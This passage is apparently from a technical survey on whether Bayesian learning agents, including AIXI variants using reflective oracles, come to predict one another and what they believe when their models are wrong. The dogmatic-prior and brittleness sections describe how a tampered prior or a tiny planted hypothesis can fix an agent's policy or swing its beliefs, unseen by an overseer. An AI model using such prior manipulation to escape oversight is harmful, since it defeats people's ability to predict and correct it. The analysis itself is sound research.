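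In the meantime, two results suggested that no such class existed. Both are easiest to follow in matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the picks agree, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each player picks heads or tails with equal probability.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that four reasonable-looking requirements on a class of strategies conflict in many repeated games, including this one. As Wyeth and colleagues restate them, the players must learn to predict each other, each must have a nearly best reply inside the class, and the class must be closed under simple changes such as swapping heads and tails. The fourth requirement, purity, is that for every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that makes only picks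 the randomising strategy makes with more than some fixed probability.

Suppose that the matcher follows a deterministic strategy from the class. Reversing all its picks gives a strategy with which the mismatcher wins every round. That strategy is also in the class, so the matcher must learn to predict it. Once she can predict it, she could win every round, but her own strategy keeps losing by construction, so it is far from a best reply.

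Purity means that she cannot avoid the problem by randomising. If the fixed probability is 0.1, the class contains a deterministic strategy that always makes a pick she would make with probability greater than 0.1. A mismatcher who plays the opposite of that strategy's pick in every round is perfectly predictable, so she could beat him every time, but she keeps losing more than one round in ten.

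In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) showed that prediction can also fail because players seldom know one another's payoffs exactly. They proved that in some games perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

Matching pennies becomes such a game if each payoff is shifted by a small random amount. Suppose the matcher gets 1.01 for agreeing on heads and 1 for agreeing on tails. If she looks only one round ahead, she is indifferent when she believes the mismatcher will pick heads with probability exactly 100/201. With any other belief, one choice is strictly better and she makes it with certainty. Her belief depends on her prior and the moves so far, and there are only countably many possible records of moves. The bonus for matching on heads is drawn from a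 continuous range, so the probability that she is ever indifferent is zero.

If both players' payoffs vary slightly at random, neither a rational matcher nor a rational mismatcher ever randomises. If both had learned to predict well, each would know the other's next pick. The matcher would copy it and the mismatcher would avoid it, but they cannot both succeed, so at least one must be predicting badly. Foster and Young attribute this to feedback, because the opponent may change his behaviour in response to what he observes, which makes the forecast wrong. The forecast probability of some action is substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

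Their conclusion covers players who learn only from each other's observed actions, so it leaves open what players could do if they knew each other's code. Failing to predict moves is also not always serious. A matcher who gives up on forecasting and tosses a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so her average score is predictable even though her individual picks are not.

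### A world with a second AIXI in it

AIXI lacks a grain of truth when its world contains another AIXI, because its model class doesn't include that world. The class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by producing better and better lower bounds. Finding the action with the highest expected reward across all those environments is harder than approximating any one of them. AIXI is therefore more incomputable than its own hypotheses, and if two AIXIs played matching pennies, neither would have its actual opponent in its model class.

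The same gap appears with a single AIXI if it has to model itself, because its hypotheses are not meant to explain its actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the obvious fix, a variant they call joint AIXI, which treats actions as data along with percepts. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that it would fail.

Joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its class, so its learning problem is unrealizable. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about those actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. They then tried the simplest environment they could think of, which returns each action as the next percept. A person would spot this pattern in a few rounds. But for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the correct percepts shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows, while the probability under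 AIXI's ordinary mixture never falls below a fixed positive number.

Rescaling the agent's predicted probabilities removes this failure. Some programs in the universal mixture stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. If the agent rescales them at every step to add up to one, it learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions the adversary picks. It is an open problem whether something similar holds for environments with randomness.

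The negative result is limited, because no program can generate the action sequences that defeat joint AIXI, and joint AIXI itself might never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The theory therefore gives no basis for predicting whether the most direct way of putting an agent inside its own model class will succeed or fail.

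### An oracle for programs that consult it

The constructive answer changes what the hypotheses can compute by letting them consult a reflective oracle. The oracle takes a program, an input and a number $p$, and reports whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than $p$. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

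This freedom to randomise avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument. Take a program that queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, so that the program outputs 1 with probability $1-r$. If $1-r$ were more than one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, which would make $1-r$ zero. If it were less than one half, the oracle would have to answer no every time, which would make $1-r$ one. Only $r=1/2$ is consistent, and the program then outputs 1 half the time.

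Some programs run forever on some inputs and output nothing, so the probabilities of their outputs can sum to less than 1. In Wyeth and colleagues' version, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle assigns the output 1 a fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every question consistently with it.

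An agent can now find out how another agent will behave without running it, which avoids the infinite regress. It asks whether the probability of a move exceeds one half, then whether it exceeds one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions determine the probability to within about a thousandth.

Leike and colleagues built their class from this device in a few steps:

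1. List every program that can consult the oracle, with any missing probability filled in. Each program on the list describes an environment.
2. Average over the list with prior weights. A program with the oracle can compute this mixture too, so once its own missing probability is filled in, the agent's belief about the world is itself on the list.
3. Estimate the expected reward of each available action under the mixture, which takes only oracle queries and ordinary arithmetic.
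4. Choose between two actions with values $V(\alpha)$ and $V(\beta)$ by writing a program that outputs 1 with probability $(V(\alpha)-V(\beta)+1)/2$, and asking the oracle whether that exceeds one half.

Step 4 deals with ties, which an ordinary computer cannot settle. If two actions have equal values, the computer can refine its estimates forever without determining whether one is larger, but the oracle always answers. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so the agent takes $\alpha$. With equal values, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is as good as the other.

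The resulting agent is also a program with access to the oracle. The list therefore includes worlds made of a computable game and several such agents, and each agent in such a world has a grain of truth about the others.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply because the class breaks the purity requirement. It contains a strategy that in round $t$ consults the oracle about the program numbered $t$ and picks the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a number, so this strategy is certain to disagree with each of them in the round with that number. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs from a continuous range, but Wyeth and colleagues use computable payoffs, of which there are only countably many. The oracle can also fill in missing probabilities so that heads and tails have exactly equal values. Two Bayesian players who know that the game is matching pennies, and who care mostly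 about the current round, therefore end up picking almost at random, although they are not designed to randomise.

That equilibrium depends on exact ties between real numbers. An agent that knows its values only to a few decimal places has to break near-ties by some other rule, which its opponent might learn.

### What happens when the game is unknown

Leike and colleagues claimed in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem follows immediately for Bayesian players using this class, if they all know the game and know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three 2016 authors, say that the earlier paper gave no proof and that the players do not need to know how the others reason. Their 2025 paper constructs the class of strategies explicitly, proves the result, and extends the oracle from binary outputs to any finite set of actions and percepts.

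Players who must also learn the game need a different rule, because a Bayesian player may consider exploration too dangerous. One such rule is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In any computable game, if every player does this, the probability that each is playing within ε of her best reply tends to one. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

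The guarantee covers only situations that arise in play. The players may hold false beliefs about situations they never reach, and would respond badly if they reached them. The guarantee also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), warns that two Thompson samplers in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma need not learn to cooperate, because constant defection is an equilibrium too. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

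### Agents that also predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) revisits the idea behind joint AIXI, using reflective oracles. Its agents hold beliefs over whole universes. A universe includes the agent's own behaviour, so the agent predicts its next action as well as its next percept. The model class covers all computable universes, and the oracle gives it a grain of truth.

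An agent's beliefs about itself can then be evidence about other agents. Two AI systems are likely to act alike if they were trained from the same base model or arrived separately at the same solution. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short programs gives more weight to such similarity, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

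This changes what the agents do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. If the opponent's choice is independent of the agent's, defecting gives the agent 1/3 more whatever the opponent does. If the agent instead believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability $c$, and treats its own choice as evidence of the opponent's, the expected payoff is $2c/3$ for cooperating and $1-2c/3$ for defecting. Cooperation is then better whenever $c$ is above 3/4. Against an exact copy, $c$ is 1, so the agent cooperates.

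Choosing the action that would be the best news is called evidential decision theory, and philosophers dispute whether it is rational. Its main rival, causal decision theory, ignores the correlation and recommends defection. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including those about how similar the others are.

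An observer also needs to know whether the agents treat their own choices as evidence. Two agents may have model classes that contain the truth, the same payoffs and excellent forecasts, and still cooperate or defect depending on this. Someone who predicted their behaviour from Nash equilibrium alone would get the case of the two copies wrong.

### What the constructions need

Kalai and Lehrer's players don't need an oracle, but they must compute exact best replies over an infinite future, and they must be given priors that already include each other's strategies. The later constructions supply such priors but require an oracle.

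No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues showed that one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce answers that converge to the oracle's, though nobody can tell how close they are. At stage $k$, the program assigns rounded answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs they concern for $k$ steps, and checks for contradictions. If adding further answers cannot avoid a contradiction, it revises earlier ones, and each answer eventually settles. Wyeth and Hutter count limit-computability as an advantage over AIXI, which nobody has shown to be limit-computable. They also call the reflective version's unlimited computation a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how that version would treat improvements to itself.

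Even with unlimited computation, all the agents must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist because the rules leave open how to fill in the probability of programs that never halt. Each oracle yields only a countable class, but every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. An agent can therefore meet another that uses a different oracle and behaves in a way that the first agent's class leaves out. Wyeth and colleagues concede that a shared oracle is hard to justify, but they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

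A shared oracle is perhaps easiest to imagine among copies of one AI system, which would all run the same approximation. Rival systems from different developers would not have this common starting point, and if each stopped its approximation at a different stage, they would disagree about some of the answers. These theorems show that it is logically possible for a rich class to contain its own best reasoners, but not that a particular machine's class contains the other machines it will meet.

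The oracle can be defended as a model of something real agents must do, since people and computers have limited time and must at some point stop reasoning about each other's reasoning and act on what they have by then. An agent with an oracle can also learn an environment that does not use one, as long as that environment is in its model class.

### A prior that enforces any policy

Even if the agent's model class contains the true environment, including other learners, the agent's behaviour can still be almost anything. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves this using what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior.

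Choose any computable policy $\pi$, sensible or absurd, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent departs from $\pi$, $\nu$ sends it to hell, which here means a reward of zero forever. Then give the agent the new mixture

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

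Every environment that had positive weight in $\xi$ still has positive weight in $\xi'$, so if the problem was realizable before, it still is.

While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The agent's confidence in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it remains 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so its expected reward from deviating is at most about 0.0099. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from following $\pi$, it will follow $\pi$.

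The agent's forecasts are almost as good as before. Its weight on the true environment has fallen by a factor of 200, which adds ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, to the upper bound on its total prediction loss over all time. It also correctly learns how much reward its own policy earns.

Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. The agent will earn 1/3 on average and keep to its policy, although tossing a coin would earn it 1/2. In matching pennies, Leike and colleagues give one dogmatic player a policy of repeating heads, heads, tails, and the other a policy of always playing heads. Neither player knows what game it is in. The matcher wins two rounds in three, the mismatcher wins one in three, and both keep to their policies forever. They never approach an equilibrium, even though each has a grain of truth about the other.

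An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune and succeeds at predicting bits, because a threat about the distant future doesn't affect its choices. An agent is also immune if it can always get back to any state in every environment in its class, and if it plans further and further ahead as time passes. The first condition rules out traps, so hell is not a credible hypothesis.

Leike and Hutter regard the dogmatic prior as unnatural, and it plainly is, but there is no agreed definition of a natural prior that would rule it out. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily different universal machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution. For ε = 0.01, a machine with the dogmatic prior needs only seven extra bits to run programs written for the original machine, so requiring such translations to be short would not exclude it. Extra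 exploration does remove the prior's effect, but the agent then has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The theorem proves that such priors exist, but not that they are common among agents anyone would build. Their existence is enough to refute the idea that realizability alone makes an agent's behaviour predictable from its goal. An overseer who knows the goal and sees that the agent's forecasts are excellent cannot tell from this whether the agent has found the best policy or avoids the alternatives because it expects them to go badly.

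## Working out what an agent with no correct model comes to believe

With a dogmatic prior, an agent can have the truth in its model class and still follow almost any policy. The next case is an agent whose model class leaves the truth out. The simplest such agent to start with only observes, like a forecaster whose forecasts nobody uses. Its data don't depend on its actions, so the only question is what it comes to believe.

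### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on a set of models, which he called the asymptotic carrier. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the theorem for the simple case where there are finitely many models, each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and every model assigns positive probability to every possible observation. The carrier is then the set of models with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, and the total posterior weight of all other models tends to zero with probability one.

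The reason is visible in the odds between two models $\nu$ and $\nu'$ after $n$ observations:

$$\ln\frac{w_n(\nu)}{w_n(\nu')}=\ln\frac{w_0(\nu)}{w_0(\nu')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\nu(x_i)}{\nu'(x_i)} .$$

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum tends to the difference between the two models' divergences. Suppose a coin is fair and the models give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7. Their divergences are 0.020 and 0.087 nats a flip, so the log-odds grow by about 0.067 a flip in favour of 0.6. After 200 flips the odds are typically around 600,000 to one. A prior of a million to one in favour of 0.7 would delay this by about 200 flips.

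So an observer who knows the truth and the model class can often predict what the agent will believe, even though all its models are wrong. But the model closest to the truth in KL divergence may not be the one the principal would want, because KL divergence weights each error by how often it matters for prediction. Suppose each observation consists of a fair coin flip and a report of whether an accident happened, and the true accident rate is one in 10,000. Model A is right about the coin but puts the accident rate at one in 100,000, while Model B is right about the accident rate but puts the probability of heads at 0.52. A's KL divergence from the truth is about 0.00014 nats per observation and B's is about 0.0008, so the agent ends up almost certain of A, even though A understates the accident rate tenfold.

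Berk also warned that the carrier may contain several models, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges to a fixed division of weight among them. Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming a correct model. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to much larger classes of models, where the speed of convergence depends on how rich the class is and how much prior weight lies near the closest models.

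### A bound that doesn't need the truth

Berk's theorem concerns beliefs in the limit. For predictions there is a guarantee that holds at every step. The log loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened. The argument behind the realizable bound works for any model $\nu$ in the class, true or false, with prior weight $w$, and it gives

$$-\ln\xi(x_{1:n})\le-\ln\nu(x_{1:n})+\ln\frac1w .$$

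The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any model in its class by at most ln(1/w), where $w$ is now that model's weight. The derivation assumes nothing about where the data come from, so they need not be random.

How useful this bound is depends on how well the best model predicts. On the diagonal sequence, which always outputs the bit to which the mixture assigns the lower probability, the agent does no better than a coin toss. The bound therefore implies that no model in its class can beat a coin toss on this sequence by more than the fixed amount ln(1/w).

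The bound also needs the comparison model to have positive weight, which only countably many models can have. Ryabko (2011), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, asked what is possible for arbitrary classes of processes, including uncountable ones. He distinguished three problems:

- In the realizable problem, the data come from some process in the class, and the predictor's error must tend to zero.
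- In the nonrealizable problem, the data may come from outside the class, but some member of the class predicts them with an error that tends to zero, and the predictor must match it.
- In the fully agnostic problem, the data may come from any process at all, and in the long run the predictor must do at least as well as every member of the class.

Whether these problems differ depends on how one measures error. Ryabko's stricter measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any event in the whole remaining future. Under this measure, any predictor that solves the realizable problem also solves the other two. But few classes have a predictor that meets this standard, and even the class of all coins with a fixed, unknown bias has none. Partial success is also impossible, because the distance tends to either 0 or 1 with probability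 one.

His weaker measure is the KL divergence of the forecast for the next observation, averaged over time. Under this measure, the three problems differ, and each is strictly harder than the one before. The fully agnostic problem still has a solution for processes with finite memory, whose next output depends only on a fixed number of recent ones. The predictor is a mixture over the finite-memory processes with rational parameters. There are only countably many of these, and they come arbitrarily close to every other finite-memory process.

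For stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time, the realizable problem has had a solution since 1988, but Ryabko proved that the fully agnostic problem has none. He takes any infinite sequence of zeros and ones and builds a stationary process that usually copies it but, with probability 1/3 at each step, returns to the start and outputs a special symbol. As a predictor of the original sequence, this process gives each correct bit a probability of about 2/3, so its log loss is about 0.58 bits per step. But by the diagonal argument, every predictor loses at least one bit per step on some sequence of zeros and ones, so it does worse on that sequence than the stationary process built from it.

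An agent that mixes a countable list of programs solves the fully agnostic problem for its own list, because an excess of ln(1/w) becomes negligible when averaged over enough time. Some performance guarantees can therefore hold even when the problem is unrealizable.

### A fair coin and two wrong models

Good relative predictions don't determine what the agent believes. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) remark in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that it is easy to construct unrealizable problems in which any Bayesian learner gives "very undesirable results". An example with a coin shows how, using figures calculated by simple arithmetic on random walks rather than taken from a published experiment.

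Suppose that the coin is fair and the agent has two models with equal prior weights. One puts heads at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so the log-odds are

$$(\text{heads}-\text{tails})\times\ln 2 .$$

Both models lose 0.059 nats per flip, so both are in Berk's carrier and the log-odds between them follow a random walk with no drift. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 80 on average, so the agent typically favours one wrong model over the other at odds near 2^80, or about 10^24 to one. In about 94% of runs, the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two models.

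The agent started with equal weights on 1/3 and 2/3, so its average probability of heads was exactly one half, which was correct. Learning moved its forecast away from that value.

The agent will also switch which model it favors infinitely often, because a walk of this kind always returns to zero, but the waits between switches can be very long. In half of all runs, the odds never return to even between flip 10,000 and flip 20,000, and in about 6% they still haven't done so by flip 1,000,000. An overseer who watched for 10,000 flips could easily conclude that the agent had settled on one model.

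Which model an agent ends up favouring here depends far more on the luck of the flips than on its prior. Two agents that watch different fair coins will favour opposite models about half the time. Two agents that watch the same coin will favour opposite models after 10,000 flips in only about 3% of runs, even if one starts at even odds and the other at a thousand to one in favour of 2/3.

A small change in the true chance of heads can cause a large change in the agent's forecast. If the chance is 0.51, the agent favors 2/3 after 10,000 flips in about 98% of runs. If it is 0.49, the agent favors 1/3 equally often. Someone who knew the true chance could predict the agent's belief in both cases. But at 0.501, the agent favors 2/3 in only about 58% of runs after 10,000 flips, and it needs a million flips to reach 98%. The number of flips it needs to settle grows with the inverse square of the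 distance between the true chance and 0.5.

The agent's total loss is much easier to predict than its belief. Over 10,000 fair flips, it loses on average about 560 nats more than a correct model would, whichever model it ends up favoring. By the bound, its loss is at most ln 2 (0.69 nats) more than that of the better of its two models. The bound applies only because the agent averages its models' forecasts. If it always predicted from the leading model alone, it would lose on average about 589 nats more than a correct model, mostly because it would rely entirely on one model when the odds were close. Legg and colleagues report a similar penalty in the realizable case, where their bound on the leading model's error is proportional to 1/w instead of ln(1/w), and so is exponentially larger.

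Biologists have met a similar problem when inferring evolutionary trees from molecular data. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* describes how a Bayesian analysis can assign steadily higher probability to an incorrect result as the data increase. This happens when the analysis compares trees that are nearly equally wrong. New priors on branch lengths improved the results.

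### Learning more slowly

The coin example suggests that the agent might do better by reacting less to its data. Bervoets and colleagues, in a version of their paper from October 2025, analyse an agent that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian one:

$$\text{new belief}=(1-\gamma)\times\text{old belief}+\gamma\times\text{Bayesian update}.$$

If the step size $\gamma$ shrinks at a suitable rate, such as $1/n$ at the $n$th observation, the agent's forecasts converge to those of the closest mixture of its models instead of the closest single model. For the fair coin, the closest mixture puts half the weight on each model, so the agent's forecast converges to one half. The theorem assumes finitely many models and independent observations from a fixed distribution.

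An agent that learns more slowly than an ordinary Bayesian may predict better but be worse at identifying the facts. Bervoets and colleagues give an example with two possible states of the world and a signal that appears two thirds of the time in the true state. The agent wrongly thinks that the signal appears one tenth of the time in that state and nine tenths in the other. The Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the slower learner settles on a probability of 7/24 for the true one. If the agent's two frequencies are swapped, the Bayesian becomes certain of the true state and the slower learner stops at 17/24. A designer who doesn't know which way the model errs therefore can't tell in advance which rule will be better at identifying the true state.

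The step size also determines whether the agent's belief settles. With a constant step, the belief can swing around the best mixture forever, though it stays close most of the time if the steps are small. If the agent updates more than Bayes' rule requires, its belief can swing wildly.

### Bayesian regression with the wrong noise

Even when one model is closest to the truth, with no tie, an agent may not learn it reasonably fast. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that this can happen in linear regression, a very common statistical task where the learner predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise.

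A longer report under the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), describes the main experiment in detail. The learner's models used between 0 and 50 inputs, or up to 100 in a second version, and all of them assumed that the noise has the same variance everywhere. In reality, a fair coin toss decided which of two types each data point was. In one type, the output was a tenth of the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. In the other, all the inputs and the output were exactly zero.

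The class contained a very good model, with the right four inputs, the right weights and a noise variance of 1/40, the true average. It was the closest model to the true distribution in KL divergence, gave the best predictions by squared error and correctly estimated its average error. It was wrong only in having the same noise variance at every point. The zero points also seem harmless, because they lie exactly where this model predicts.

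Averaged over 30 runs, standard Bayesian learning nevertheless did badly. The posterior favoured models with too many inputs, and its predictions had large squared errors, which it underestimated. It recovered in very large samples, but needed more data to do so with 100 available inputs than with 50. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead used data that fitted the constant-noise assumption, the same method worked very well, and the additional inputs made no difference.

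They attribute the failure to what they call hypercompression. A mixture of models can behave differently from each of its members. In this experiment, complicated models whose predictions differ at most points all predict roughly zero when every input is zero. The mixture's predictive distribution is therefore narrow at these easy points and wide elsewhere, which resembles the real pattern of noise better than any single model in the class does. The mixture achieves a good log loss, as the ln(1/w) bound guarantees, even though the posterior puts its weight on models that are individually poor and gives bad predictions by squared error.

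This doesn't contradict Berk's theorem, which doesn't limit how long convergence can take. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but have not proved, that with infinitely many inputs the posterior would never recover. They did show that their setup violates one of the weakest known conditions that guarantee convergence to the closest model. Peter Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that such a failure can occur in a related but more artificial classification problem.

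Their remedy is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' theorem to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$w_n(\nu)\propto w_0(\nu)\,\nu(x_{1:n})^{\eta}.$$

At $\eta=1$ this is standard Bayes, and at $\eta=0$ the agent never learns. SafeBayes goes through the data in order and picks the rate that would have predicted best. One version scores each rate by the average loss of the individual models in the posterior, so a posterior can't score well by mixing poor models. In a simpler experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as it did with well-specified data, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. When the models were correct, it did only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

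The 2014 report calls the data "evilly chosen", so the experiment doesn't show that the problem is common. The 2017 paper does cite later work in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes on several real data sets. But in its supplement, Grünwald and van Ommen say that SafeBayes can't solve some misspecification problems.

A fixed lower rate does little good in the coin example. A rate of 0.4 multiplies the log-odds by 0.4, so after 10,000 flips the typical odds are 2^32, or about four billion to one, instead of 2^80. The agent still favours the same wrong model as it would under Bayes' rule, and switches models at the same flips. Bervoets and colleagues point out that, in general, when there is one closest model, the lowered rate leads to the same final belief as Bayes' rule. It can help a great deal before the agent reaches that belief, as the regression experiment shows,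 but it doesn't move the agent towards the best mixture.

### How much a tiny change in the prior can do

In the coin example, even a thousandfold change in the prior odds seldom mattered. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) reach an apparently opposite conclusion in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. They give conditions under which arbitrarily small changes to the prior and model class produce arbitrarily large changes in the agent's posterior estimate of some quantity. Their results concern continuous systems about which the agent has only finite information.

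A toy calculation, much simpler than their theorem, illustrates how this can happen. An agent has recorded 40 binary readings, and all its models treat them as fair coin flips, so each model gave this exact record a probability of 2^-40, about one in a trillion. Suppose one billionth of the prior weight had instead gone to a new model that predicts exactly this record and then a disaster. No event's prior probability would change by more than a billionth, but after the 40 readings the agent would favor the disaster model at odds of about 1,100 to one. The dogmatic prior, by comparison, needed almost all of the agent's initial weight.

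Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. An agent that learns must shift a lot of weight towards a model that predicts the data much better than its rivals, even if that model was tailored to the data. They suggest that Bayesian inference may be missing a stability condition like the ones engineers use when solving continuous equations in small numerical steps. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the brittleness holds more generally and doesn't appear to come mainly from the Bayesian method.

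One good objection to reading this as a prediction about ordinary agents is that, in the toy case, whoever changed the prior had to know the readings in advance. Suppose someone instead spread the same billionth of probability evenly over a trillion tailored models, one for each possible record. One of them would fit the readings, but it would have so little weight that the odds against disaster after the readings would be about a billion to one. The result describes the worst possible small change, which someone who didn't know the data would rarely make.

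The effect of a small change to the prior also depends on the kind of change. If a programmer alters every model's prior weight by at most 1% of its value and leaves the models themselves unchanged, the posterior odds between any two models change by at most about 2%, whatever the data. Rounding errors of this kind are harmless. Adding a new hypothesis may not be, even with a tiny initial weight, if the person who wrote it can foresee or control what the agent will observe.

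### Unpredictability before any action

If an agent only watches, its log loss stays close to that of its best model on any data, even when none of its models is correct. The claim that no theorem applies without a correct model is therefore too strong for such an agent. But an observer may still lack a useful guarantee about other things, such as the agent's squared error, its estimate of its own accuracy, or which model it will believe after a realistic amount of data.

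The agent's belief is sensitive to details mainly when several models are almost equally wrong. Knowing the model class and the true distribution is then not enough to predict the belief, because it also depends on which observations happen to come up. If one model is clearly less wrong than the others, this problem eventually goes away, but the regression experiment shows that this may take too long to help.

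Beliefs that never settle are rarer. In the coin example they require an exact tie, which has probability zero if the coin's bias is drawn from a continuous distribution. But symmetry can produce exact ties, and a near tie can look like an exact one for as long as anyone observes the agent. A larger model class might make near ties more common, because more of its models could be wrong by almost the same amount. It might also contain a model that is clearly better than the rest, so a more intelligent agent's beliefs need not be less stable.

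A near tie matters only if the models disagree about something important. If two models' forecasts of tomorrow's temperature differ only in the tenth decimal place, the agent can switch between them every day with no noticeable effect. But in the coin example, the agent switches between expecting mostly heads and expecting mostly tails, so anyone who followed its forecasts when betting would have to switch too.

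## Working out what the agent does when its actions shape its data

When an agent acts instead of only observing, its beliefs determine its actions, its actions determine its data, and the data determine which model fits best. If the agent's model class contains the true model, that model fits at least as well as any other, whatever the agent does. When every model in the class is false, the best-fitting model may depend on which action the agent takes. Berk's theorem identifies the closest model for a fixed stream of data, so applying it here requires first knowing what the agent will do, and that depends on the model it comes to believe.

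### An equilibrium between actions and beliefs

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, deal with this circularity by looking for patterns of behaviour that are consistent with the beliefs they produce. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of rounds in which the agent takes action $a$, let $Q(\cdot\mid a)$ be the true distribution of results, and let $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)$ be the distribution that model $\theta$ predicts. The distance of a model from the truth is then a weighted KL divergence:

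$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

The pattern $\sigma$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that gives weight only to models with the smallest $K(\sigma,\theta)$, and every action with a positive share has the highest expected payoff under that belief. With several players, each must meet both conditions given what the others do. Actions that the agent never takes have weight zero in the sum, so the data don't restrict its beliefs about them.

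To find an equilibrium, an analyst guesses a pattern, works out the closest models, and checks whether the pattern is optimal under them. In Esponda and Pouzo's main example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. True average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one. The monopolist believes that average sales equal $a-b\times\text{price}$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true sales figures fit $a=42$ and $b=4$, both outside those ranges.

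If he always charges 10, the best-fitting models predict sales of 2 at that price, but they all predict more revenue at a price of 2, so he would switch. If he always charges 2, the best-fitting model has $a=40$ and $b=3$. It predicts the sales of 34 exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100 instead of 68, so he would switch again. He must therefore mix the two prices, which he will do only if he is indifferent between them. That requires $a=12b$. The best-fitting model satisfies this only if he charges 2 in 35 rounds out of 36, which gives $a=40$ and $b=10/3$. He then believes that either price earns about 66.7, but the low price earns 68 and the high price earns 20.

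Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one equilibrium exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, as long as the models are not too rigid about what they rule out. In their example of excessive rigidity, an agent chooses between left, which succeeds a quarter of the time, and right, which succeeds three quarters of the time. The agent considers two models. In the first, left never succeeds and right succeeds three quarters of the time. In the second, each succeeds a quarter of the time. The payoffs make left the better choice under the first model and right the better choice under the second. No equilibrium exists, because using left at all refutes the first model, while using only right supports it and so gives the agent reason to switch to left. The agent's behaviour is still easy to predict. It will try left sooner or later, left will eventually succeed, and the agent will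 then choose right forever.

They also prove that if behaviour settles, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The proof adds small random shocks to the payoffs and assumes that agents are myopic, meaning they care only about the current round. The result also holds for patient agents if all the closest models predict the same consequences for the actions actually taken. The theorem does not establish whether behaviour settles.

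### Actions that refute the models recommending them

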